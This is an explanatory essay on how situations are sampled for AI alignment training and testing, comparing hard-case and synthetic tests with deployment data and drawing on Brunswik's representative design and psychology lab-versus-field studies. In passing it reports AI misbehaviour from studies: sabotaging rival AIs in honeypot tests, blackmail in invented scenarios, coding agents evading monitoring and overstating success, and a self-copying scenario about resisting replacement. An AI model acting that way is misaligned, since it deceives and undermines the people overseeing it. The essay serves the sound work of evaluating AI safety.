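# Representative sampling of situations for alignment training and testing

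## Where do the situations used to train and test AI models come from?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, a model can continue almost any kind of writing, including the words of a patient adviser or a swindler. Developers then use alignment training to try to make the model behave as intended, such as by telling users the truth and refusing to help with serious crimes. An alignment test checks how far that training has worked. The tester places the model in a situation, records its response, and has a person or another model judge the response against a written standard. Developers publish the results in a system card, a safety document that accompanies a new model. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes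 both an alignment assessment and tests of the model's abilities, such as its cybersecurity skills.

Here, a "situation" is everything a model receives before it responds: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any tools, along with the results they have returned. It could be a single question about how long to boil an egg, or a company mailbox full of other people's correspondence, with instructions to read it and reply where needed. The mailbox task is agentic, meaning that the model acts through tools over many steps rather than only conversing.

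Every form of alignment training needs a supply of situations. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often conversations that already contain a good reply. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the version OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the scores are based on human judgements. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. When testers can see it, they can check it for intentions that the answer leaves out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn to reason this way through reinforcement learning.

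The people who train and test a model cannot cover every situation its users will bring, so they have to choose some. Those situations come from four places.

### Four sources

People write some of them. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's broadest alignment test, reports that the test uses about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions. Starting from a description, an "investigator" model interacts with the model under test, inventing the user's messages and the results of tools as it goes. A separate judge model then scores the session on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. Anthropic runs 2,300 such sessions on each new model and uses the scores to compare releases. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, it reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour on this audit.

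Language models write other situations from start to finish. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and sees an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. A test built like this is called a honeypot test because it offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave. The paper also describes a second collection, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid in the Pacific Northwest asks whether automated defences should be allowed to interrupt more of the network without human approval. The approval rule dates from an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude invented the architect, the rule and the incident. This method appeals to developers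 because a model can write any number of such cases, including ones that no user has ever brought.

A third source is logs of real conversations between users and a released model, from which testers pick the hard cases. OpenAI built its "Production Benchmarks" around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. Comparing a new model with an old one on cases chosen because the old one failed them also puts the old model at a disadvantage. OpenAI makes this point about another of its tests, a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacker models wrote to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. As expected, the earlier models score lower on it.

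Finally, a tester can sample the logs at random. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took a random subset of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had newer models generate a new final reply to each. About two thirds of these conversations had at most two user messages, and some 3%, or about 3,000, consisted of a single greeting. Nobody writing an alignment test would include that many greetings, but a random sample does because users send them.

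Researchers can also use logs to study how models behave without running a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe overstatement of success, each in around 2% of sessions. Such findings are limited to models already in use, and they come after any damage has been done. A model that hasn't been released has no logs. The nearest substitute is deployment simulation, in which researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove the last reply from each and have the new model write one.

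The first three sources are the usual ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the industry's pre-release tests as a mixture of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and real prompts selected for difficulty or severity. It also points out that developers use these tests for two purposes: to see how a model copes with rare situations, and to learn which kinds of misbehaviour will appear after release and how often. A set of hard cases suits the first purpose very well, but it contains no information about frequencies, which the second purpose requires.

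### From kinds of situation to a failure rate

Let *p* be the deployment distribution, which consists of the situations that arise when a released model is used, each weighted by how often it occurs. Let *q* be the test distribution, which consists of the situations in a test, each weighted by its share of the test. Defining either distribution requires choosing a unit to count, such as a message or a conversation. Williams and colleagues sampled single user messages uniformly, so a conversation with thirty messages was thirty times as likely to contribute one as a conversation with a single message. Sheahan and Carroll sampled whole conversations, which gives both conversations equal weight.

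Now sort the situations into kinds. Write *p*(*k*) for the share of kind *k* in real use, *q*(*k*) for its share of the test, and *f*(*k*) for the proportion of responses within that kind that fail. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates within the kinds:

failure rate in use = Σ *p*(*k*) × *f*(*k*)

failure rate on the test = Σ *q*(*k*) × *f*(*k*)

The sum runs over all the kinds of situation, and the shares in each line add up to 1. For a single type of misbehaviour, the first quantity is its prevalence in use. Both lines describe the same model and, for now, assume the same failure rates within each kind. Only the shares differ, and that difference alone can reverse a comparison.

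Two hypothetical models face two kinds of situation, hard dilemmas and routine requests. Model A handles dilemmas badly and routine requests very well. Model B is much better at dilemmas but somewhat careless with routine requests.

| | Fails on dilemmas | Fails on routine requests | Test with half dilemmas | Use with one dilemma per thousand requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 0.1% | 10.05% | about 0.12% |
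| Model B | 5% | 0.5% | 2.75% | about 0.50% |

On the test, A's failure rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or 10.05%, which is nearly four times B's. In use, A's rate is 0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%, and B fails about four times as often as A. A has the lower failure rate only when dilemmas make up less than about 2.6% of situations, so a tester who does not know how common dilemmas are in use cannot tell which model will fail less often.

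B may still be the better model to release even though it fails more often overall, because a failure rate counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. In a million requests that include a thousand dilemmas, A fails 200 dilemmas and 999 routine requests, while B fails 50 dilemmas and 4,995 routine requests. If a failed dilemma does more than about 27 times the harm of a failed routine request, B is the safer model. This is why tests made of hard cases exist, and they are a sensible way to look for grave failures. But the rates of 10.05% and 2.75% don't predict how often the models will fail in use.

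Real models have shown the same kind of reversal. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with its successor GPT-5.1 on responses that break the company's rules on violent wrongdoing. In production, the rate of these responses fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. On hard prompts that OpenAI had picked from its logs, the rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, which would have led anyone relying on those prompts to expect the problem to get worse. The hard-prompt rate was about fifty times the production rate for GPT-5 and about two hundred times for GPT-5.1, so no fixed conversion factor would have turned one into the other. Different weights would produce such a split, though chance variation in the hard set might too. Across three successive releases, the hard prompts gave the right direction of change in 16 of 27 comparisons, slightly better than chance.

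The half-and-half test in the invented example measured all four failure rates correctly, so a tester can still get the right answer from it by reporting the rates separately and weighting each by how often that kind of situation occurs in real use. But this requires knowing *p*, and the best evidence about *p* is in private logs. The test must also include every kind of situation that matters, since a kind with no test cases has no measured failure rate to weight.

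A less obvious requirement is that *f*(*k*) be the same in the test as in use. A model may behave differently in an invented dilemma and a real one that share a label, and correcting the weights will not fix this. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) gives evidence that this happens. It compares safety tests with production situations that called for a comparable decision, using agentic tasks in which the model meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six models studied succeeded less often in the tests. Reassuringly, they behaved better in real use than the tests suggested, but a test that underestimates how well models behave is still a poor guide to which model to release.

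### Measurement and carry-over

So far, the issue has been whether test results for a fixed model describe its behaviour in deployment. Training raises the separate issue of whether behaviour learned in one set of situations carries over to real use. People often confuse the two issues because both involve a chosen set of situations that represents a much larger one, but a mismatch between the sets has different consequences for testing and training.

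In a test, a mismatch between *q* and *p* makes the average failure rate wrong, unless the failure rates happen to be equal across kinds of situation or the errors happen to cancel. The effect of a mismatch in training can't be calculated this way, because one set of internal parameters produces all of the model's responses, and adjusting them on one kind of situation can change *f*(*k*) for kinds that the training never included. How far the change extends depends on what the model learned. From a thousand examples of an AI declining to blackmail an engineer, it might learn a general reluctance to coerce people, or only a habit of declining when the story contains an engineer and a secret, since both fit the examples perfectly.

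Training can carry over to situations very different from those it used. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on the advice conversations, such as the one about the power grid, reduced misconduct in honeypot tests where the model itself faced the temptation and acted through tools. Those tests were out-of-distribution (unlike the training situations) in two respects: who faces the dilemma, and whether the model acts or only talks. A developer who had rejected the advice conversations because they looked nothing like the target situations would have lost useful training data.

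The same work also describes a case where training did not carry over to new situations. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the alignment data consisted of ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chatting, but it was not enough once the models acted through tools. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute much of Claude 4's misconduct in the honeypot tests to that gap. A difference between training situations and real ones is therefore a reason to test the model further, though the difference alone doesn't show whether training will carry over. The further test has to use situations unlike those in the training data, and somebody has to choose those situations too.

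## Why did Brunswik argue that situations must be sampled like people?

Psychologists had to choose which situations to test people in long before there were language models to test. The fullest treatment of this problem is Egon Brunswik's *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). Brunswik studied how people judge the sizes of objects and the characters of strangers. He came to think that most experiments, however careful, could not show how well people make such judgements in ordinary life, because the experimenters had made up the situations.

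### A double standard

Experimenters know that they can't draw conclusions about people in general from one volunteer. Psychologists of Brunswik's time recruited plenty of people, but were much less careful about choosing what to show them. Brunswik gives examples from research on whether anyone can judge intelligence or personality by appearance. In one study, 274 judges rated just 12 children. In another, 323 judges watched films of 15 students. One psychologist even relied on a newspaper story about a crowd that could not tell a railroad president from a criminal seated on the same stage. The crowd may have been large, but it saw only two men and might have done well with a different pair.

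Brunswik called this a double standard. His former student Kenneth Hammond complained in *Representative Design* (1998) that a leading social psychology journal still published such studies several times a year.

Some standard statistics show why extra judges don't help. Suppose that *n* people each respond in *m* situations, and that the experimenter has drawn both at random. The uncertainty in the average response, expressed as a variance, has three parts:

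variance of the average = *P*/*n* + *S*/*m* + *R*/(*n* × *m*)

*P* measures how much people differ from one another, *S* measures how much situations differ, and *R* covers everything else, such as one person reacting unusually to one situation. Adding judges shrinks the *P* and *R* terms but leaves *S*/*m* unchanged. Brunswik suspected that *S* is usually the bigger problem, since people probably resemble one another more than situations do. If the experimenter picks the situations by hand, the formula understates the uncertainty, because it assumes a random draw. Alignment tests have the same limitation, since running a model a thousand times on one scenario gives a precise answer about that scenario only.

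### How experiments rearrange the world

Brunswik also objected to how experimenters built their situations. In what he called systematic design, the experimenter varies one or a few factors in regular steps and holds the rest constant, so any change in the response must come from the factors that varied. This is a very good way to find causes, but it changes which factors occur together.

Sometimes an experiment makes two factors vary together. In a classic test of length judgement, an observer compares two lines at the same distance. The longer line always casts the longer image on the retina, so the experimenter can't tell whether the observer is responding to the line or to the image. In daily life, a larger object often casts a smaller image, as a distant house does compared with a cup at arm's length.

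Other designs separate factors that normally occur together. When Brunswik had judges rate photographs of soldiers, the soldiers all wore the same clothing and held the same posture, which removed any clues those might have given. A factorial design, which uses every combination of the chosen values equally often, separates all of its factors at once. In one study of rats pulling strings, the researchers combined three values of each of five factors into 243 conditions, which left no correlation between any two factors. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage point out in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (2004) that such a design can also produce combinations that never occur in the world.

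The correlations matter because people rely on them. Dhami and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail, who has to guess whether the defendant will abscond. The judge may go by the defendant's ties to the community and, when the file doesn't mention them, use age instead. Brunswik thought that substituting one cue for another in this way was central to how people cope with an uncertain world. An experiment that makes age and community ties unrelated removes the reason for substituting one for the other.

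A result from many people in a few invented situations is evidence of how other people would respond to those situations, but not of how people respond in the situations they normally meet. Brunswik argued that to learn the latter, the experimenter has to define a population of situations and sample from it, as one would with people. He called this representative design.

### Sampling situations, or rebuilding them

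Brunswik preferred random sampling. He tried it in a study published in 1944, in which an assistant followed a Berkeley student through her ordinary days for four weeks. At irregular moments, the assistant stopped her, asked her to estimate the size and distance of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the true values. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, observes that Brunswik chose a procedure for picking tasks but not the tasks themselves, which came from the student's daily life.

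The procedure produced 174 situations. Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the length to be judged lay at right angles to the student's line of sight, and found that her estimates correlated highly with the true sizes. Judges who rated intelligence from the soldiers' photographs had done far worse, with correlations between zero and 0.1. So people seem to be good at judging size in ordinary surroundings, and not only in laboratories. The high correlation may overstate the student's accuracy, though, because the largest objects were about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and over such a range someone could misjudge every object by a third and still get a very high correlation.

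The study had only one subject, so it provides little evidence about how much people differ. *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik’s Representative Design* (Wolf, 2005) describes the method as turning the usual data table on its side, with many situations and few people instead of the reverse. A test of a single language model already has this layout.

Hammond developed a second form, in which the researcher constructs the situations but preserves the statistical structure of the environment: the range of each cue, how often each value occurs, how the cues correlate with one another and how well each predicts the outcome. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which Hammond and others asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways from ten cues, such as lane width. The researchers took eight cues from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes. They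 could then compare the engineers' judgements with seven years of accident rates.

Representative sampling takes a lot of work, and most researchers skip it. Dhami and colleagues examined 42 studies in Brunswik's tradition that used invented cases. The researchers combined the cues factorially in 33 of them and kept a representative pattern in only three. Model-written scenarios are also invented cases, so the same requirement applies to them. Each detail of a scenario can be plausible even if the combination hardly ever occurs, and a writer can't know how often it occurs without measuring real use.

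### What "ecological validity" meant

Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the correlation, in a given environment, between a cue and the thing it indicates. Researchers often use the term differently, to praise an experiment for being lifelike.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) give a good example in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, though they measure validity as a proportion of correct choices rather than as a correlation. They consider pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in which only one city had a football team in the top division in 1988/89. The city with the team was larger in 91% of these pairs, so the team had an ecological validity of 0.91 as a cue to population. This number describes the cities, so it would be different for another set of cities, and finding it requires no experiment on people.

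Hammond traces the looser meaning to the 1970s and regards it as a corruption of two ideas, since people who ask for ecological validity usually want representative design. Researchers can check a correlation against the environment, but they can't check whether a study is "realistic" unless someone specifies which environment it should resemble. Hammond notes that one psychologist complained of too much ecological validity in the field while others complained of too little.

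### Overconfidence as a test case

By 1990, psychologists had a lot of evidence that people overestimate their own knowledge. In a typical experiment, people answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and said how confident they were in each answer. Of the answers they were 100% sure about, only about 80% were right. Warnings and rewards did little to change this.

Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the questions. Quiz writers like tricky questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone wrongly picks New York. Someone who relies on a rule that usually works will do badly on a quiz full of exceptions to it.

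A simplified version of their theory makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. Let *v* be the share of cases in the environment where a cue points to the right answer, and let *s* be its share in the quiz. A person who has learned *v* from experience and relies on that cue will be *v* confident and *s* correct:

overconfidence = *v* − *s*

With the football cue, *v* is 91%. A person whose confidence matches *v* will look overconfident by 31 percentage points if a quiz writer picks pairs of cities so that the cue works in only 60% of them, and underconfident by 9 points if it works in all of them. Random sampling makes *s* roughly equal to *v*, so the apparent over- or underconfidence should disappear.

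To test this, the researchers gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the other, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs.

| Questions | Answers correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
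|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen general-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| Randomly sampled city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |

In a second experiment with 97 new students, overconfidence was 14 to 16 points on the chosen questions and 2 to 4 points on the random ones, depending on the response scale. Picking questions at random therefore removed most of the overconfidence, which years of attempts to correct people's judgement had failed to do. In the first experiment, warning people about overconfidence had made no difference, and a prize for good performance had made some of them more confident but no more accurate.

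The two sets also differed in topic, which could have explained the difference in overconfidence. To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the 50 general-knowledge questions, and overconfidence returned in full. This ruled out topic as the explanation, but difficulty could still explain the difference, because the random set was also much easier. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) addressed this by reviewing 130 data sets. Dhami and colleagues report that, even after controlling for difficulty, the reviewers found pronounced overconfidence on average where researchers had selected the questions and close to none where they had sampled them representatively.

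Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after the fact that one knew the answer all along, shows a similar pattern. In an experiment by Winman, 14 of 20 people did better in hindsight than in foresight on selected questions, but only 3 of 20 did so on representative ones.

### How much does design usually matter?

These results support Brunswik about as strongly as one could expect, because the quiz writers had selected questions according to whether people get them wrong, which is also what the experiments measured. The evidence is weaker where the selection is less direct. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information in representative and unrepresentative cases. Of these, six reported differences and three did not.

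In one of the six, livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven cues when they judged the breeding quality of pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they judged pigs in photographs. However, there were 64 descriptions and only eight photographs, and eight is far too few to detect the influence of many cues. In another, students deciding how likely they were to buy a car gave two cues different weights in the two conditions, but both sets of weights predicted their other choices equally well. Studies of visual perception have found little or no difference between the two kinds of design. So representative sampling can change a result completely, but it doesn't always, and nobody can tell whether it will without trying it.

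### Objections and replies

Many psychologists have said that representative design is too demanding. Brunswik agreed that it was a "formidable task in practice". Following a student around for four weeks, for example, produced only 93 usable judgements. Technology has since made it easier. Hogarth contacted 34 people by mobile phone at random moments and collected about 1,200 everyday decisions. Stored records of what people did reduce the work further, and a company that runs a chatbot already has them.

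A more serious objection is that leaving situations as they are makes causes hard to separate. Brunswik proposed separating them afterwards with statistical methods such as partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables are related once the influence of a third is removed. This works poorly when the variables almost always occur together. Dhami and colleagues recommend using both designs, and they cite an experiment by Rieskamp and Hoffrage that shows what each contributes. Participants picked the most profitable of four real companies so that the researchers could learn which of several strategies they were using. With randomly drawn companies, any two strategies predicted the same choice 92% of the time on average, so the researchers could hardly tell from the data which one people used. With companies chosen so that the strategies predicted different choices, the differences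 were clear. But the strategies' average accuracy in predicting people's choices also fell from 81% to 51%, so someone who saw only the chosen cases would have badly underestimated how well the strategies describe ordinary choices.

Another objection is that a researcher can never sample enough situations to cover their variety. A small random sample is imprecise, as the term *S*/*m* shows, but researchers can estimate the imprecision and reduce it by adding situations. They cannot do this with a small set of favourite situations. Almaatouq and colleagues have proposed a different way to gain coverage, called integrative design, in which researchers map out the possible experiments on a question and sample from the map. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024), in *Representative design*, reply that this cannot guarantee that results hold outside the experiments. A map of what is possible does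 not include how often each possibility occurs. However, representative design needs a defined environment to sample from, and Brunswik conceded that his 1944 study had not defined one precisely.

Finally, some experimenters say that they don't want to generalise to daily life, only to test a theory, so any situation in which the theory makes a prediction will do. Hogarth considers this argument as it appears in economics, where researchers often describe tasks abstractly because the theory is abstract. He grants that an abstract task is representative of an abstract theory, but finds the reasoning circular, since the theory is useful only if it predicts behaviour in the actual economy. He regards abstract experiments as a first step.

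His main evidence is that people respond differently to problems with the same logical structure. In one problem, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. When asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule, most people choose A and 4, or only A. The correct answer is A and 7. But if the rule is that only people over 21 may drink alcohol, and the cards represent a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, people easily see that they must check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. A psychologist who used only the letters and numbers would conclude that people cannot test a simple rule.

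The objection does hold for claims that something is possible. The card problem proves that people can fail at this kind of reasoning, even if nobody meets such cards in daily life.

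## Do results from artificial tasks hold in the field?

Brunswik gave reasons to distrust results from invented situations, but only data can show how often such results mislead. Psychologists have studied many topics both in the laboratory and outside it, which gives us plenty of results to compare.

### Effects in the laboratory and the field

Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, looked for meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) that reported laboratory and field results separately. He found 82, which contained 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects. Each effect is the strength of a relationship, such as that between a leader's style and a team's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the "field" results came from studies that were merely more realistic, for example because they used real groups instead of groups the experimenter had put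 together.

| | Pairs | Correlation between laboratory and field effects | Effects that changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subfields, without one outlier | 216 | 0.71 | 30 of 215 (14%) |
| Industrial and organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |

The overall figure is close to the 0.73 that Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, obtained from 38 pairs. They concluded that laboratory research generally produces truths rather than trivialities. Mitchell thought this conclusion too broad, because the correlation falls to 0.55 when research about work is excluded. Social psychologists also tend to study smaller effects, and 23% of small laboratory effects changed sign in the field, compared with 3% of large ones.

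Laboratory and field effects can differ greatly even when they are highly correlated. In Mitchell's data, the difference between them averaged only 0.01, but its standard deviation was 0.18, and the average effect was just 0.17. A laboratory effect therefore typically differed from its field counterpart by about as much as the average effect, but the differences went in both directions and cancelled out. Differences don't always cancel out. Vanhove and Harms compared 203 pairs of laboratory and field effects from research on work in *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* (2015), and found an average effect of 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. A correlation doesn't measure this kind of shrinkage, because halving every field effect would leave it unchanged.

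### Effects are not individuals

It is tempting to read the 0.71 as showing that people who behave generously or aggressively in a laboratory also do so elsewhere. But it concerns something else. Suppose that researchers show some people an appeal from a charity and measure how much person *i* gives:

giving in the laboratory = *a* + *b* × appeal + *u*(*i*)

giving in the field = *A* + *B* × appeal + *v*(*i*)

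"Appeal" is 1 for people who saw it and 0 for the rest, so *b* and *B* are its effects in the two settings. The terms *u*(*i*) and *v*(*i*) measure how far person *i* departs from the average. Mitchell correlated *b* with *B* across many topics. Predicting who will be generous requires a correlation between *u* and *v* across many people, which we can't infer from *b* and *B*.

For example, an appeal might raise the share of people who give from 40% to 60% both in the laboratory and in the street. If giving in one is unrelated to giving in the other, then among people who saw the appeal, 60% of those who gave in the laboratory will give in the street, and so will 60% of those who refused in the laboratory.

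AI developers also use tests for these different purposes. They might test whether a training method reduces deception (a question about *b*) or which of several models is the most honest (a question about *u*). To predict how often a model will deceive users, they also need the overall level, which a test can get wrong even if it gets *b* and *u* right.

### Economic games and generosity

Economists often measure generosity with simple games such as the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with a stranger, who has no say. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) tested whether such games predict what people do when they don't think they are in an experiment.

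Researchers recruited 363 people to visit a London laboratory on three days. On the second day, the participants played seven games about sharing, trust and cooperation. On the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left. Outside, an assistant asked each of them for one of five things: help carrying boxes, the use of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

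The researchers correlated eight game decisions with six measures of behaviour outside the games, which were the five situations and a combined measure of the three kinds of donation. One of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Two thirds of the correlations among the game decisions themselves were significant, so the players had not been choosing at random.

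The study's main weakness is that each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, and some game decisions came from only half of them. The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), added a meta-analysis of earlier studies, in which the average correlation was 0.14 and about 40% of the correlations were significant. A study with 50 people would detect a true correlation of that size only about one time in six. The games probably predict generosity, but very weakly.

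One might blame noise, since a single act on a single afternoon is a crude measure of how generous someone is. Noise weakens correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of laboratory measure × reliability of field measure)

Reliability is how consistent a measure would be if repeated, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a later study, *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (2023), suggests that noise is not the main problem. Wang and Navarro-Martinez made the dictator game more and more like a field situation in which a woman with a collection bucket asked participants for a donation as they crossed a university square.

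| Laboratory game | Correlation with donation in the square |
|---|---|
| Divide €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
| Divide €5 with a charity | about 0.18 |
| Same, but participants first earn the money by typing | about 0.58 |
| Same, but a woman with a bucket asks for the donation | 0.65 |

Each correlation comes from about 100 people, and the last increase is small enough to be chance. But a single donation that correlates at 0.65 with anything can't be mostly noise. By the formula, correcting for noise in the field donations would raise the standard game's correlation from 0.21 to about 0.32 at most. So the standard game predicted poorly mainly because it differed too much from the situation in the square.

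The last version of the game closely resembled the field situation, and the improvement in prediction did not extend beyond that situation. When the same people later received an email about volunteering, the more realistic games predicted who would follow the link no better than the less realistic ones.

### Hypothetical and real shocks

Many alignment tests present moral dilemmas, and psychologists have long done the same with people. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, asked students to rate the options in ten dilemmas, most of which involved sacrificing one person to save several. A week or two later, 192 of them came to the laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to a shock machine. The experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the machine would give a painful but non-lethal shock to the five mice in one cage, unless they pressed a button to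 redirect it to the single mouse in the other. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of this scene and said what they would do.

Of the students who read about the mice, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of those who faced the cages did not press it. The earlier dilemma ratings predicted students' answers about the hypothetical mice but did not significantly predict the real choice. They did predict how quickly people pressed the button and how much doubt and discomfort they felt.

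Critics mostly attacked the finding that the ratings did not predict the choice. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this but said that the study had too few participants to test the difference. The published numbers support this. Each additional point in favour of sacrificing one to save many multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the hypothetical version and by 1.35 in the real one. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real version, which includes 2.14.

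Plunkett and Greene (2019) combined each student's ratings of the two options into one score and found a borderline relationship between that score and the student's real choice. They also argued that such dilemmas are meant to reveal how moral thinking works in everyone and should not be expected to predict who will do what. This is a good defence of the dilemmas as a research tool, but in making it they concede that the dilemmas predict behaviour poorly.

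Another problem is that participants doubted the shock machine was real. They said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55% sure no shock would come, although excluding the most sceptical did not change the results. The study gives fairly good evidence that people's answers to a hypothetical question can be wrong about how often they will act, but much weaker evidence that those answers do not help predict which people will act.

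### Short bias tests and long outputs

Researchers have begun to make similar comparisons for language models. Lum and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models: Beyond Trick Tests and Towards RUTEd Evaluation*, examined whether the usual tests of gender bias about occupations agree with tests closer to real use ("RUTEd" stands for "realistic use and tangible effects"). The usual tests elicit a very short response, such as a pronoun for a nurse or an engineer.

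One study took three measures from existing short tests of gender bias: how far a model avoids assigning a gender, how far it favours one gender overall, and how far it follows occupational stereotypes. It applied matching measures to three kinds of longer text, namely children's bedtime stories, English-language exercises, and personas (invented profiles of typical users). Across seven models, the short and long tests did not agree. Choosing the least biased model on the short tests identified the least biased model on the long tests no more often than chance.

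With only seven models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The long tasks were also based on the researchers' own idea of realistic use, not on a sample of real requests. The study therefore compares two kinds of artificial test and doesn't show how well either predicts bias in real use. But it does give a strong reason not to treat a score on short answers as a measure of how biased a model is in general.

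### Questionnaires and agents

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make a broader argument about the many safety tests that describe a scenario in a few sentences and ask the model to judge an action or choose one. In one test, the model is a babysitter who can either keep a child safe and entertained or expose the child to something potentially lethal. Researchers often present such tests as measures of something as general as safety or trustworthiness.

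The authors doubt that a model's questionnaire answers show how it will behave as an agent. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. In the authors' example, the model reads in a questionnaire that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would see a workspace with lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about the new release. It would have to work out for itself that it was being replaced, and nobody would suggest copying. It could also combine many small actions, respond to their results, and use the scaffold's memory and planning.

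This shows that the two situations differ, which makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that models behave differently in them. Some of the cited evidence concerns ability. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this is little evidence of what the model is inclined to do. Two other cited studies are more relevant because they compare chat with agentic tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic ones.

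The paper also argues that models' answers can't be reliable reports of behaviour, because they often change when the wording changes in trivial ways. This is a good objection to relying on a single answer, but a tester could ask the question in a hundred wordings and record how often the model chooses the harmful option. The paper questions whether averaging helps, because the options are different kinds of behaviour and not quantities. But a yes-or-no choice has a frequency, which might predict something about the model's behaviour.

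A questionnaire could rank models correctly even if it misjudged how often they misbehave. For example, if every model misbehaved ten times as often when acting as an agent as it did in the questionnaire, the order of the models would stay the same. To find out whether questionnaires do rank models correctly, someone would have to give many models both kinds of test and correlate the results, as Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did with people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young don't do this, and they acknowledge that the question is still open.

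They propose testing agents in realistic environments, which removes one difference from real use. But adding tools to an invented scenario doesn't make it representative. One study they cite found that agents used blackmail in up to 96% of runs of an invented scenario, but that rate doesn't measure how often agents blackmail people in real use. Chat tests can make models look safer than they are as agents. Hsu and Arnesen found that agentic tests can also mislead, by making models look worse than they are in use.

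Researchers can check whether a test works by trying it on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test misses these models, it is useless. Catching them shows that it can detect a strong tendency, but its scores may still not track how ordinary models behave after release. Settling that requires data from real use.

They expect alignment training on chat to have the same problem, but the evidence is mixed. Claude 4's chat training did not carry over well to tool use, but the advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used did reduce misconduct by agents.

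### What the human evidence can say about models

The studies of people give good reason not to assume that a test score predicts conduct, but they don't show how well scores predict conduct in models. The correlation of 0.14 between behavior in games and generosity depends on how people respond to money, strangers and being watched, so there is no good reason to expect the same number from a set of language models.

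People and models also encounter real situations differently. A student in front of a cage of mice has an experience that a student reading about mice lacks, whereas a model receives an input in both cases. If a test exactly reproduced the input from a real situation, including every tool result, the same model with the same settings would give each response with the same probability, whether or not anyone could get hurt. Any difference in the model's behavior between testing and use must therefore come from differences in the inputs, including small clues that affect its responses but that the tester overlooks.

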